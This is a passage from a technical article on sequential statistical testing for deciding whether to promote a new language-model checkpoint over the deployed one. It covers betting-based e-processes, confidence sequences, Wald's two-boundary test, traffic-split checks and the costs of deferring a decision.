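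No method can help if the incumbent never takes an action that the candidate would take. That rules out logs from a system that always makes the same choice in the same situation, including a language model that always returns its most likely answer. Even with some randomness, whole answers are difficult to reweight because the weight for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the candidate is 2% more likely than the incumbent to produce each of 500 tokens, the weight is about 20,000.

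Conversations raise another difficulty, because the user's next message depends on the model's last reply. Waudby-Smith and colleagues assume that earlier actions do not affect later situations or rewards. Without that assumption, their intervals still cover the candidate's value, but only given the history that the incumbent produced. Log-based estimates therefore suit small, separate choices, such as whether to show a suggestion. To learn how users react to a new model's full answers, the developer needs random assignment, though a paired test can first screen out poor candidates with little effort.

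### Counting users, not messages

The p-value of 0.04 from comparing 5,000 edits per version is valid only if the edits are independent. But one programmer may keep nearly every edit and another very few, so edits from the same user are correlated. If each user makes m edits and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times its value for independent edits. With 100 users per version, 50 edits each and a correlation of only 0.1, that factor is 5.9, and the p-value rises to about 0.40. A developer who ignored the correlation and ran a nominal 5% test on two equally good versions would find a difference about 42% of the time, even if they checked the results only once.

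The simplest remedy is to give each randomly assigned user one score, such as the share of that user's edits that persisted. That works for a single test at the end, but the score changes as the user keeps working. Standard sequential tests allow for new users arriving between looks but assume that a user's result is final once it enters the analysis. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)* calls the resulting error the "peeking problem 2.0".

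An *open-ended* metric averages all of a user's data so far. In one of Spotify's examples, a user's first three daily measurements are 15, 10 and 12, so the metric records 15, then 12.5, then 12.3. In simulations with up to 20 measurements per user, a standard sequential test on such a metric exceeded its 5% error rate, and the excess grew with the number of measurements. The excess was smaller when a user's measurements were correlated, because each new one then changed the average less. The effect being estimated can also change during the test. If a new version helps most on a user's first day, the average effect depends on how many users joined recently.

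A *cohort-based* metric avoids this by measuring every user over the same window, such as the first seven days, and not updating the result afterward. With a seven-day window, the developer gets no result for a week, during which a team on Cursor's five-hour cycle would produce more than 30 new checkpoints. The alternative is to keep the repeated measurements and account for their correlation. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* reports that three such methods brought the false positive rate back to 5% in every simulated setting.

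### Outcomes that arrive late

A model version can change when an outcome happens as well as whether it happens. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, simulate a treatment whose rewards come sooner but are smaller, so that it leads early and loses later. They therefore estimate, at each calendar time t, the total reward that would have arrived by then if every user enrolled so far had received the candidate, minus the same total for the incumbent. An outcome that hasn't arrived yet counts as zero.

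Delay undermines the usual proof that a test is anytime-valid. That proof relies on a *martingale*, a running quantity whose expected future value, given the record of what is known so far (the *filtration*), equals its present value, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Lindon and Kallus show that with delay, the error in the estimated difference between the versions is generally not a martingale under any filtration, so the proof can't use it.

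Their argument uses the fact that a martingale's later changes are uncorrelated with its present value. The covariance between its values at an earlier time s and a later time t must therefore equal its variance at s. Neither quantity depends on the filtration, so if they differ for any pair of times, the process is not a martingale under any filtration.

An example with one user shows the failure. Suppose the user is equally likely to get either version, and would succeed on day 1 with the candidate or on day 3 with the incumbent.

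| | User gets the candidate | User gets the incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: estimated difference (true value 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Day 1: error | +1 | −1 |
| Day 3: estimated difference (true value 0) | 2 | −2 |
| Day 3: error | +2 | −2 |

The variance of the error on day 1 is 1, but its covariance with the error on day 3 is 2. Anyone who knew the first error could predict the next change exactly, which is impossible in a fair game. If both outcomes arrived on the same day, the error would change only once, leaving no later change to predict.

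Each version's error is a martingale when taken separately. The candidate's error moves only on day 1 and the incumbent's only on day 3, each up or down with equal probability. But each error needs its own filtration, which reveals the user's assignment when that version's outcome would arrive. Lindon and Kallus therefore compute a separate confidence sequence for each version, using half of the total error probability for each (2.5% out of 5%), and add the two margins of error to get an interval for the difference.

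They tested this by reassigning 500 simulated users 200 times. The intervals for the two versions contained the true values throughout in 96.0% and 97.0% of runs, against a target of 97.5%. The interval for the difference did so in 99.0%, against a target of 95%. Chance could explain the two small shortfalls in 200 runs, though the guarantee is only approximate in small samples. In a real *canary test* at Netflix, which gives a new software release to some devices before a full launch, the method showed an increase in out-of-memory crashes almost immediately, although such crashes can take minutes or hours to appear on any one device.

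The main drawback is noise. Subtracting a predicted outcome to reduce it would preserve the martingale only if the developer applied the prediction exactly when each version's outcome would arrive. Nobody knows when the outcome would have arrived for the version a user didn't get. Counting the rarer event does reduce the noise. If 80% of edits persist, scoring deletions instead of surviving edits cuts the variance of the weighted score from 3.2 to 0.8.

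### Users who affect one another

All these calculations assume that a user's outcome depends only on that user's own version. This assumption can fail when two programmers share a codebase. If the candidate writes clearer code, a colleague using the incumbent may benefit just as much, and the measured difference shrinks towards zero. A slow candidate that shares servers with the incumbent can slow both down, which hides the difference in speed. The developer can assign whole teams to one version or give each version its own servers, but assigning by team makes the team the unit of analysis, and there are far fewer teams than users.

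Ride-hailing companies can't separate the users in a city into independent groups, because they all share the same drivers. Instead, the companies run *switchback experiments*, which randomly assign the whole city to one version for a set period, then randomize again for the next. But as Ham and colleagues point out, high prices in one period can make passengers delay their trips, which adds to demand in the next. With two versions and three periods, there are eight possible sequences, and the company observes only one. Without further assumptions, it can estimate the effect of using the new version now, given what came before, but not the effect of having used it all along.

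The same difficulty arises when a developer randomly assigns each message, instead of each user, to a model. The incumbent may then have to repair code that the candidate wrote two messages earlier, and the log will record the failure as the incumbent's.

### Checking the traffic split

The weighted score is correct only if the real assignment probabilities match the recorded ones. A *sample ratio mismatch* is a gap between the intended and observed splits that is too large to be chance, and it is usually a sign of a bug. In *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*, Lindon and Malek cite one case in which a faulty algorithm skewed the assignment, and another in which data processing removed users from the treatment group depending on their outcomes.

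Analysts commonly look for a mismatch with a chi-squared test, which compares the observed number of users in each version with the expected number. The test is valid for a single look, so they tend to run it after collecting the data, when the experiment may already be unusable. Lindon and Malek's test can run after every assignment. It can be understood as a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the split is wrong. Before each user arrives, the gambler estimates the probability of each version as (1 + users assigned to it so far) / (all users so far + number of versions). Once the user is assigned, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by the estimated probability of that version divided by its intended probability. If the split is as intended, the game is fair, and by Ville's theorem the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Analysts can therefore declare a mismatch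 at the 5% level as soon as it does.

With two versions and an intended even split, eight users in a row on the same version would raise the wealth to about 28. In Lindon and Malek's example, the intended shares for three groups are 10%, 40% and 50%, but a bug makes them 10%, 30% and 60%, and the test detects the mismatch at the 144th user. Spotify (2020) describes continuously checking all its experiments for such mismatches.

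Smaller faults can bias the comparison long before the check detects them. Suppose both versions succeed 80% of the time, but the system loses 1% of the candidate's records, all of them failures. The candidate's measured success rate rises to 80.8%. A test at the 5% level with about 76,000 users in total would detect that false gain four times out of five. Even a single chi-squared test on the counts would need about 310,000 users to have the same chance of detecting the mismatch. A developer who keeps a separate list of assignments can find the missing users by comparing that list with the final data.

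## Building a test that can be read at any time

Suppose the developer has a trustworthy stream of discordant pairs, each a win or a loss for the candidate, and wants to check the tally after every pair without raising the risk of a false promotion. The developer can use a gamble like the one that checks the traffic split. The gambler again starts with a wealth of 1, but now bets on each pair that the candidate will win. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the gambler has no edge and will probably never get rich, however long the game lasts, so a large fortune is evidence that the candidate is better.

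### A bet on every discordant pair

Before each pair, the gambler stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth, where λ is between 0 and 1. A win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1, a win followed by a loss takes the wealth from 1 to 1.1 and then to 0.99.

Let p be the probability that the next pair is a win, given all the earlier pairs. The expected multiplier is

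p(1 + λ) + (1 − p)(1 − λ) = 1 + λ(2p − 1)

Under the null hypothesis p is at most ½, so the expected multiplier is at most 1 and the wealth cannot grow on average. This remains true if the gambler changes λ from pair to pair, provided that the gambler sets each stake before seeing the result. The wealth is an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that is never negative and that, if the null is true, has an expected value of at most 1 no matter when someone decides to stop.

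The wealth can be used as a test because of Ville's theorem, which also underlies the traffic-split check. In its general form, *Ville's inequality*, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the null is true. To prove it, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 1/α or after n pairs, whichever comes first. Quitting early cannot make an unfavourable game favourable, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. Let P be the probability of reaching 1/α within the n pairs. The gambler leaves with at least 1/α in those cases and at least 0 in all others, so the expected final wealth is at least P/α. Therefore P/α ≤ 1, so P ≤ α. Since this holds for every n, it also holds for a game with no end.

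The developer therefore promotes the candidate when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. The developer can check the wealth after every pair, ignore the test for a week, or stop because a release is due. The promotion stands even if the wealth later falls below 20, because the inequality covers every moment at once. For colleagues who expect a p-value, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues explain in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that 1 divided by the highest wealth so far is a p-value that remains valid at any time.

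### How much to bet

Every λ gives a valid test, but the choice has a large effect on power. Because the wealth multiplies, its logarithm adds up from pair to pair, and the average change per pair is

g = p ln(1 + λ) + (1 − p) ln(1 − λ)

This growth rate is highest at λ = 2p − 1, known as the Kelly bet after John Kelly, who popularised the idea in 1956. A gambler who instead maximised expected wealth would stake everything on every pair. At a 55% win rate, expected wealth would grow by 10% per pair, but the gambler would have a 99.7% chance of going broke within ten pairs.

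If the candidate wins 55% of discordant pairs, the best bet is λ = 0.1, and log-wealth grows by about 0.0050 nats per pair (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). Wealth reaches 20 when log-wealth reaches ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, which takes about 600 pairs on average. If the two versions disagree on 6% of inputs, the test needs about 10,000 inputs to collect those pairs, and the candidate's overall success rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the current model's.

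At a 60% win rate, the test needs about 150 pairs, and at 51% about 15,000. The best growth rate is close to (2p − 1)²/2, so halving the candidate's edge over 50% quadruples the number of pairs. A stricter significance level increases the number less. At α = 0.1%, a level a developer may need for later updates, the threshold rises fifty-fold to 1,000, but the test needs only about 1,400 pairs at a 55% win rate.

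Betting too much is worse than betting too little. A stake of more than about twice the best one loses wealth in the long run, even though the candidate is better. With λ = 0.5, a win and a loss leave 75% of the wealth, and a 55% win rate isn't high enough to make up for that. The log-wealth falls by about 0.089 per pair on average, so more data usually makes the evidence look weaker. The chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 16%, so the developer would usually miss a real gain.

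ZayxShawn fixed λ at 0.5 in the PACE experiments, so the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of discordant pairs. This suited a test with 40 problems and a very large improvement, because the wealth reaches 20 after eight straight wins, compared with 32 when λ = 0.1. On live traffic, where most good candidates are only slightly better, a test with λ = 0.5 would miss nearly all of them.

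### When the win rate is unknown

The developer rarely knows the win rate beforehand. One remedy, called a *mixture*, is to divide the starting wealth among several gamblers who use different values of λ, and add up their wealth. If each gambler's expected wealth can't grow under the null, neither can the expected total, so Ville's inequality applies to the total as well.

Suppose three gamblers split a starting stake of 1 equally and use λ = 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. Once any one of them has multiplied their share by 60, their combined total is at least 20. The table gives the approximate number of pairs each strategy needs at the 5% level, which is the log of the required growth divided by the growth rate.

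| True win rate | λ = 0.1 throughout | λ = 0.5 throughout | Three-way split | Best single bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | wealth shrinks | wealth shrinks | 20,500 | 15,000 |
| 55% | 600 | wealth shrinks | 820 | 600 |
| 60% | 200 | wealth shrinks | 270 | 150 |
| 75% | 66 | 23 | 31 | 23 |

The split is never the fastest strategy, but it works across the whole range. A developer who doesn't know the win rate could spread the stake evenly over every λ between 0 and 1, which would take about 1,000 pairs at a 55% win rate.

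The developer has to account for every betting strategy tried, including those that lose. Running three strategies at the 5% level and reporting only the most successful could raise the risk of a false promotion to as much as 15%. Ramdas and colleagues call this "e-hacking" and warn that betting scores do not prevent it.

Another remedy is to learn the bet from past data. Before each pair, the gambler estimates the win rate from the earlier pairs and sets λ to twice the estimate minus 1, or to 0 if the estimate is below one half. Using the raw win rate is risky early on. After three straight wins it is 100%, so the gambler would stake everything, and a single loss would permanently reduce the wealth to zero. Adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the record lowers the estimate to 80% and the stake to 0.6.

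A simulated drug trial by Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, shows how much a poor bet can reduce a test's chance of detecting a real benefit. Their gambler bets on pairs of patients, one from each arm of the trial, and a pair counts as a win if only the treated patient responds. Patients respond 45% of the time with the treatment and 30% without it, and each arm has room for 200 patients. With the best bet, λ = 0.31, the test detected the benefit in 72% of trials. With λ = 0.5 it did so in 59%, and with λ = 0.1 in only 12%. The false positive rate stayed below the 2.5% limit for every λ they tried.

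### Scores, users and margins

The same game works for scores that aren't just right or wrong. Let D be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on the same input, with both scores between 0 and 1. The gambler multiplies the wealth by 1 + λD, which is 1 + λ when the candidate scores 1 and the incumbent scores 0, 1 − λ when those scores are reversed, and something in between otherwise. If the expected value of D given the past is zero or less, the wealth again cannot grow on average.

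Scores also help when one user supplies many pairs. The proof requires that a win be no more likely than a loss after every possible history. Correlated results break this condition because after several wins from one user, that user's next pair is also likely to be a win, even if the candidate is no better on average. The developer can again use one score per user, averaging D over a fixed window and placing a single bet on the average.

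If each user is randomly assigned only one version, the gambler can bet on inverse-probability-weighted scores. With an even split, these scores lie between −2 and 2, so λ must stay below ½ to keep the wealth positive. For success-or-failure outcomes, *Anytime-valid testing and confidence intervals in contingency tables and beyond* (Turner and Grünwald, 2022) builds e-values that compare two separate groups directly and allow them to differ in size. These tests often reached a decision earlier than classical methods such as Fisher's exact test.

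To test non-inferiority with a margin ε, the developer adds the margin to every score. The null hypothesis is that the average of D is −ε or lower, and the multiplier becomes 1 + λ(D + ε). Ties now count as evidence against the null hypothesis, because a tie is better than an average loss of ε or more.

Suppose the two versions are equally good and disagree on 6% of inputs, and the margin is one percentage point. The best λ is about 0.16. A win then multiplies the wealth by 1.16, a loss by 0.84 and a tie by 1.0016, so it takes about 108 ties to make up for one loss. The wealth reaches 20 after about 3,600 inputs, about 3,400 of them ties. A test with separate groups and a single look needed 19,800 observations per version for the same margin.

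### Confidence sequences

A developer usually wants to know how large the gain is, as well as whether there is one. The developer can estimate its size by running many games at once, one for each possible value m of the true average difference. In each game, a gambler bets on D − m instead of D. The gambler puts half of the starting wealth on the average being above m and half on its being below, to allow for errors in both directions. When a game's wealth reaches 20, the developer crosses out its value of m. The values that remain form the current interval.

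If m is the true value, its game is fair, so by Ville's inequality the developer has at most a 5% chance of ever crossing m out. Every interval in the series therefore contains the true value with probability at least 95%, simultaneously across the whole series, which makes the series a confidence sequence. The same sequence works for every non-inferiority margin, so a reviewer who would have chosen a stricter margin can check it against the same interval.

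These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. For normally distributed scores with a known standard deviation σ, one version that Ramdas and colleagues describe gives, after t observations, the average plus or minus

σ √[(1 + 1/t) × ln((t + 1)/α²) / t]

At the 5% level, this interval is 1.7 times as wide as a standard 95% interval after 100 observations, twice as wide after 10,000 and 2.3 times as wide after a million. The developer can tune the formula to make the interval narrowest at a chosen sample size, but even at that size it is about 55% wider than the standard one.

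For bounded scores, the betting method adapts to the actual variation in the data. If two versions disagree on 6% of inputs, the standard deviation of D is about 0.24. A formula that allows for the worst possible variation between −1 and 1 has to use σ = 1, so its intervals are about four times as wide and it needs about 17 times as much data for the same precision.

Some metrics, such as latency, have no upper limit. An exact confidence sequence for their average needs a limit on the variance from outside the data, because any sample could miss a very rare and very large value. In 2021, Waudby-Smith and co-authors proposed *asymptotic confidence sequences* for such cases. Ramdas and colleagues explain that these replace σ in a formula like the one above with the standard deviation of the data so far. If the data are not too prone to extreme values, the result approaches an exact confidence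 sequence fast enough that the difference becomes negligible relative to the interval's width.

However, the approximation is not guaranteed to hold at any particular sample size. If two versions give the same result on the first 30 inputs, the observed standard deviation is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero even if the versions differ. The betting test's wealth would still be 1. Asymptotic versions are good enough for average latency or cost over many thousands of requests, if the developer waits for a large sample before the first look. For rare failures, or decisions after a few dozen discordant pairs, the exact betting test is safer and takes no extra computation.

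### What the freedom to stop costs

At a 55% win rate, a developer who looks only once needs about 620 discordant pairs for 80% power at the 5% level. The betting test with λ = 0.1 must be allowed to run to about 880 pairs for the same power, about 40% more. But half of such tests reach 20 and stop within about 470 pairs, and the average length is about 510, including those that run to 880 without a decision.

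A *group-sequential* test, such as the one in Pocock's lymphoma trial, lies between the two. The developer sets a maximum sample size and divides the permitted error among a limited number of looks, usually with a *spending function*, which sets how much of the error the test may have used by each stage. The thresholds account for the data that successive looks share. A common choice, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, requires very strong evidence at first and only slightly more than a single test would at the end. In Sokolova and Sokolov's trial with 20 looks, the difference between the arms had to exceed 9.6 standard errors at the first look but only 2.1 at the last, compared with 1.96 for a single test.

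Spotify, which sells an experimentation platform, says that group-sequential boundaries add only a few percent to the maximum sample, while anytime-valid (also called always-valid) methods can require 50% more. In the running example, adding a few percent would bring the maximum to about 640 pairs.

Simulations with a fixed maximum sample show the same difference, measured as power. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* compared methods on 500 users per group with a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) used 100 observations and an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

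| Simulation | Single look | Group-sequential | Anytime-valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | – | 89–93% | 67–77% |
| Sokolova and Sokolov | – | 86% | 72% |
| Koning and van Meer | 91% | – | 79% if the bettor knows the effect, 47% if the bettor must learn it |

In Sokolova and Sokolov's trial, both sequential methods used an average of about 140 patients per arm when the treatment worked. Only the group-sequential test detected the benefit in 14.1% of trials, and only the betting test did in 0.2%. The gap depends heavily on effect size. When the treatment raised the response rate from 10% to 30%, the group-sequential test had 99.9% power and the betting test had 98.3%. When it raised the rate from 30% to 40%, they had 53% and 29%. Since updates to a deployed model tend to be small, developers are likely to face the larger gap unless they have plenty of traffic.

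Group-sequential tests have this advantage only if the developer predicts the sample size well. In Spotify's simulations, the group-sequential test's power fell to between 71% and 83% when experiments ended short of the planned size, and its false positive rate rose from 5% to 7 or 8% when they ran past it. An anytime-valid test doesn't need a planned sample size. With no deadline and a bet that adapts to the data, it will typically detect any real gain eventually, which is why *Distribution-uniform anytime-valid sequential inference and the Robbins-Siegmund distributions* (2023) calls such procedures "tests of power 1".

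Spotify uses group-sequential tests by default because its data arrive in daily batches and its traffic is predictable. Spotify's *What is Always-Valid Inference?* recommends anytime-valid tests when the sample size is uncertain, when monitoring has no planned end, or when outside events may force a decision. All three can apply to a new model version. But a developer with steady traffic who is willing to plan five looks per candidate would need about a quarter fewer pairs at most with a group-sequential test than with the betting test. The developer could also run both tests and promote the candidate as soon as either passes, provided that their significance levels add up to the intended level.

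### Why every valid test is a bet

Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020) proved in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* that every admissible anytime-valid test or confidence sequence must use nonnegative martingales, which are the fortunes of gamblers who play fair games and never go into debt. A method is *admissible* if no other valid method always does at least as well and sometimes better, so a developer has nothing to gain from a method that avoids betting. If the null hypothesis covers many possible distributions, there is one game for each, and the evidence is the smallest of the resulting fortunes. The theorem doesn't specify which bet to choose, so the developer still has to find a powerful one.

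The same paper shows that if the probability of ever making an error is at most α, then so is the probability of an error at any time chosen afterwards. An auditor can therefore read off a confidence sequence's interval for the day before an incident, even though the incident determined the choice of day.

Koning and van Meer use martingales to turn an ordinary single-look test into an anytime-valid one. At each moment, they compute the probability that the final test will reject, given the data so far and assuming the null is true. This probability starts at α and ends at 0 or 1, so dividing it by α gives a wealth that starts at 1 and ends at 0 or 1/α.

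A single-look test on 616 pairs promotes the candidate if it wins at least 329. If the candidate has won 220 of the first 400, it needs 109 of the remaining 216. A candidate no better than the incumbent would win that many at most 47% of the time, so the wealth is 0.47/0.05, or about 9.5. A gambler who had bet λ = 0.1 throughout would have 7.4.

This construction has the full power of the single-look test at the end, which is why Koning and van Meer call anytime validity "free". However, the probability rarely reaches exactly 1 before the last few observations, so the test seldom permits an early promotion. In their example, it passes 99.9% after 77 of 100 observations but is still below 1. The developer can make early promotion more likely by planning the final test at a slightly stricter level of 4.75% and promoting as soon as the probability reaches 95%. The overall error is then at most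 4.75/0.95, or 5%. The developer still has to choose the final sample size in advance, as with a group-sequential test.

Designers of clinical trials have used the same quantity for decades under another name. In an *adaptive design*, researchers may change the rest of a trial after seeing the first results, for instance by enrolling more patients. They control the false positive rate using the *conditional error*, the significance level that remains available for the rest of the trial. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, proved that the two approaches are formally equivalent, with the conditional error equal to α times the gambler's wealth, up to a maximum of 1. They also showed that when the distribution of the data under the null is known, tests based on e-values can often be improved without exceeding the permitted error,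 because they tend to leave part of it unused. Sokolova and Sokolov's betting test, for example, had a false positive rate of 1.2% when the limit was 2.5%.

The equivalence gives the developer a way to finish a test quickly. Suppose the wealth is 10 and the level is 5%, so the conditional error is 50%. The developer can stake everything on the candidate winning most of the next 101 discordant pairs. If the null is true, this bet succeeds at most half the time, so a win can double the wealth. If the true win rate is 55%, the wealth reaches 20 with 84% probability, compared with about 63% over the same 101 pairs if the developer keeps betting λ = 0.1. If the bet fails, the wealth falls to zero and no later evidence can raise it. That risk makes sense when the candidate will soon be obsolete, but not when plenty of traffic is still to come.

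## Choosing between promotion, rejection and deferral

If the wealth hasn't reached 20, that doesn't show that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. Suppose a candidate wins 55% of discordant pairs and the test bets λ = 0.1. After 200 pairs, there is about an 88% chance that the developer still won't have promoted it. For a candidate no better than the incumbent, the chance is more than 99%. These probabilities are so close that a lack of promotion is almost no evidence either way.

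Falling wealth can also be misleading, because an oversized bet tends to reduce wealth even when the candidate is better. Koning (2026) warns in *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* against treating a low e-value as evidence against the alternative hypothesis. To reject a candidate on evidence, the developer needs a test designed to produce evidence against it.

### Wald's two boundaries

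Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* compares two exact hypotheses, for example that the candidate wins 50% of discordant pairs and that it wins 55%. After each pair, the developer updates the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the results so far at a 55% win rate divided by their probability at 50%. A win multiplies the ratio by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, and a loss multiplies it by 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. The ratio therefore equals the wealth of a gambler who bets λ = 0.1.

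The developer promotes the candidate when the ratio reaches an upper boundary A and rejects it when the ratio falls to a lower boundary B. Let α be the permitted chance of promoting a 50% candidate and β the permitted chance of rejecting a 55% candidate. Wald's boundaries are approximately

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α)

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, A is 16 and B is about 0.21. Every sequence of results that ends in promotion is at least A times as probable at a 55% win rate as at 50%. The total probability of these sequences is 1 − β at 55% and α at 50%, so 1 − β ≥ Aα. The same argument for sequences that end in rejection gives β ≤ B(1 − α). The formulas for A and B treat these inequalities as equalities, which is only approximate because the ratio usually jumps slightly past a boundary.

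This test uses about 380 pairs on average if the true win rate is 55% and about 270 if it is 50%. A test that looks at the data only once needs about 620 for the same error rates. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, for independent observations from a fixed distribution, no test with error rates as low has a smaller average sample under either hypothesis. But the proof covers only the two win rates chosen in advance. The test rejects a candidate that wins 52% of pairs about three times in four, even though that candidate is better than the incumbent.

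The upper boundary is 16 instead of 20 because the lower boundary ends some runs that would later have produced a false promotion. (Brannath and Fischer point out that without a lower boundary, Wald's test is the same as the anytime-valid test.) A developer who uses 16 must therefore stop testing a candidate once the ratio falls to 0.21. If they sometimes continue, the risk of a false promotion could rise to 1/16, or 6.25%.

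Some adaptive clinical trials use the same trade-off. One design multiplies the p-values from two stages and compares the product with a threshold. At the 5% level, researchers who commit to abandoning the trial whenever the first p-value exceeds 0.5 can raise the first-stage success threshold from 0.9% to 2.3%. A developer who wants to be free to overrule a rejection should keep the promotion threshold at 20.

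### Evidence for rejection

The developer can avoid assuming an exact win rate by running two e-processes on the same data. One gambler bets that the candidate is better, as before. The other bets that the candidate's gain is smaller than δ, the smallest gain worth having. If D is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, the second gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(δ − D) at each input. If the true gain is δ or more, this wealth cannot grow on average, so a large value is evidence that the gain is smaller than δ.

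Suppose δ is 0.6 percentage points, which corresponds to the candidate winning 55% of the time on the 6% of inputs where the versions disagree. The developer might promote at a wealth of 20 but reject at 5, accepting up to a 20% chance of dropping a useful candidate. That makes sense if another candidate will soon be ready.

| Wealth against "not better" | Wealth against "better by at least δ" | Conclusion | Decision |
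|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | below 5 | The candidate is better, by an uncertain amount | promote |
| below 20 | 5 or more | Any gain is smaller than δ, and the candidate may be worse | reject |
| below 20 | below 5 | The data fit both a useful candidate and a useless one | defer |
| 20 or more | 5 or more | The candidate is better, but by less than δ | promote only if switching costs little |

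The developer can use the full error probability for each test. A false promotion requires a true gain of zero or less, and a false rejection requires a true gain of at least δ, so no candidate can be at risk of both. If the true gain lies between zero and δ, neither promotion nor rejection is an error.

Rejecting a candidate on these terms does not show that it does harm. To show harm, the developer needs another e-process, one that measures evidence against the hypothesis that the candidate is at least as good as the incumbent. The developer can also use this e-process to take users off a bad candidate early. Undoing a promotion requires separate thresholds.

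### What a five-hour cycle can decide

A developer on a five-hour cycle who can run both versions on 3,000 inputs an hour gets 15,000 inputs per cycle and, at 6% disagreement, about 900 discordant pairs. With λ = 0.1 throughout, the wealth against a 55% win rate is 1 divided by the wealth against "not better", so the developer promotes when the wealth against "not better" reaches 20 and rejects when it falls to 0.2. The approximate chances of each outcome by the end of the cycle are as follows.

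| True win rate | True gain | Promoted | Rejected | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 4% | 92% | 4% |
| 52% | 0.24 points | 20% | 66% | 14% |
| 55% | 0.6 points | 74% | 18% | 8% |

At this rate, five hours is usually enough to reach a decision about a gain of 0.6 points. Without the rejection rule, the test would promote the 55% candidate about 80% of the time, but nearly every useless candidate would stay in testing until the cycle ended.

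If the evidence has to come from users' reactions, the developer must assign users at random and needs far more of them. With a success rate near 80%, detecting the same gain would take about 150,000 users in five hours. If it takes an hour to learn whether an edit persisted, users who arrive in the last hour contribute no evidence.

Smaller steps take much longer to confirm. A gain of 0.12 points, or a 51% win rate, needs about 250,000 inputs, which would take 83 hours. By then the developer would have trained 16 more checkpoints. But if gains accumulate evenly, five such steps add up to 0.6 points, which one cycle's inputs can usually confirm. The developer could test every fifth checkpoint for full promotion and give the ones in between to a small share of users to collect fresh training data. This would delay improvements by up to a day, and one bad step could go unnoticed among four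 good ones.

### The cost of waiting

Deferral has its own drawbacks. On a service with a million requests a day, keeping the incumbent for another five hours when the candidate is 0.6 points better causes about 1,250 extra failures. Continuing to test on live users can also do harm. If a tenth of the traffic goes to a candidate that is two points worse, it causes about 420 extra failures in the same period. Another version may also replace the incumbent during the test, in which case the results compare the candidate with a model that is no longer in use.

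To weigh these costs, the developer can calculate the *value of information*, the expected improvement in a decision from seeing more data first. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, derive a formula for it. Let the developer's current belief about the gain be a normal distribution with mean M and standard deviation s, and let e be the standard error of an estimate from the new data alone. With θ = s²/(s² + e²) and m = M/s, the value is

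s × [√θ × φ(m/√θ) − |m| × Φ(−|m|/√θ)]

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal distribution.

If the developer expects a gain of 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.17, and another 15,000 paired inputs would measure the gain with a standard error of 0.2 points, the formula gives the extra data a value of about 0.011 points per request for as long as the decision matters. Waiting one cycle for the data forgoes an expected 0.1 points per request during that cycle. Deferral is therefore worthwhile only if the decision will matter for more than about nine further cycles, or roughly two days.

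Even when a new checkpoint will arrive in five hours, the promotion decision can matter for much longer, because the new checkpoint will start from the promoted one's weights and may inherit its faults. This weakens the calculation's apparent support for immediate promotion. The formula also covers only the average gain, so the candidate must still pass its guardrails.

### Deadlines and time limits

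A developer can also stop a test for *futility*, when the remaining data are unlikely to change the outcome. If the wealth is 0.5 with 300 pairs left before the deadline, it must grow forty-fold for the candidate to be promoted. Even a candidate that wins 55% of pairs would have only about a 15% chance of reaching that level, so it may be better to use the traffic to test the next candidate. Like a tester's veto, stopping for futility cannot increase false promotions.

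When a deadline passes without a decision, the developer should keep the incumbent and record the candidate as expired rather than failed. With an anytime-valid test, the developer may instead extend the deadline and continue from the current wealth. Restarting from a wealth of 1 and ignoring the first attempt would give a useless candidate a second chance of promotion, with a probability of up to 5%.

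*TIMEGATE* (Chakraborty, Das and colleagues, 2026) proposes *time-boxed gates*, which promote a version only if it meets its quality thresholds and all the required work fits into a set period. To save computing, the system evaluates most versions on 10% of the test set. It runs the full evaluation when a score is within two percentage points of the threshold, and every tenth cycle as an audit. In a simulation of 100 cycles with a language model that classifies the sentiment of short texts, this cut evaluation computing by 66% and led to no mistaken promotions. But the simulation reused runs in which the partial and full evaluations almost always agreed, and Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that this guaranteed there would be no mistaken promotions.

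The two-point margin looks too narrow. The full test set has 872 examples, so a 10% slice has about 87, and a score near the 80% threshold has a standard error of about four points. A model that scores 76% on the full set would score above 82% on the slice about 8% of the time, and the system would promote it without a full evaluation. With a sequential test, the developer could keep adding examples until the evidence was strong enough. Chakraborty and colleagues list this as a next step.

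### Is 5% the right level?

Many economists and statisticians who study A/B tests argue that a fixed 5% significance level is the wrong rule for choosing between products, because it ignores the size of the possible gain and the loss from missing it. In the model of Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, a firm should adopt an idea whenever its expected gain, given past experience and the new data, is above zero. If past gains average M with standard deviation s, and the new estimate has standard error e, the firm should adopt the idea when the estimate exceeds −M × e/s² standard errors. If past gains average zero, the firm should adopt any idea with a positive estimate, which amounts to a 50% significance level.

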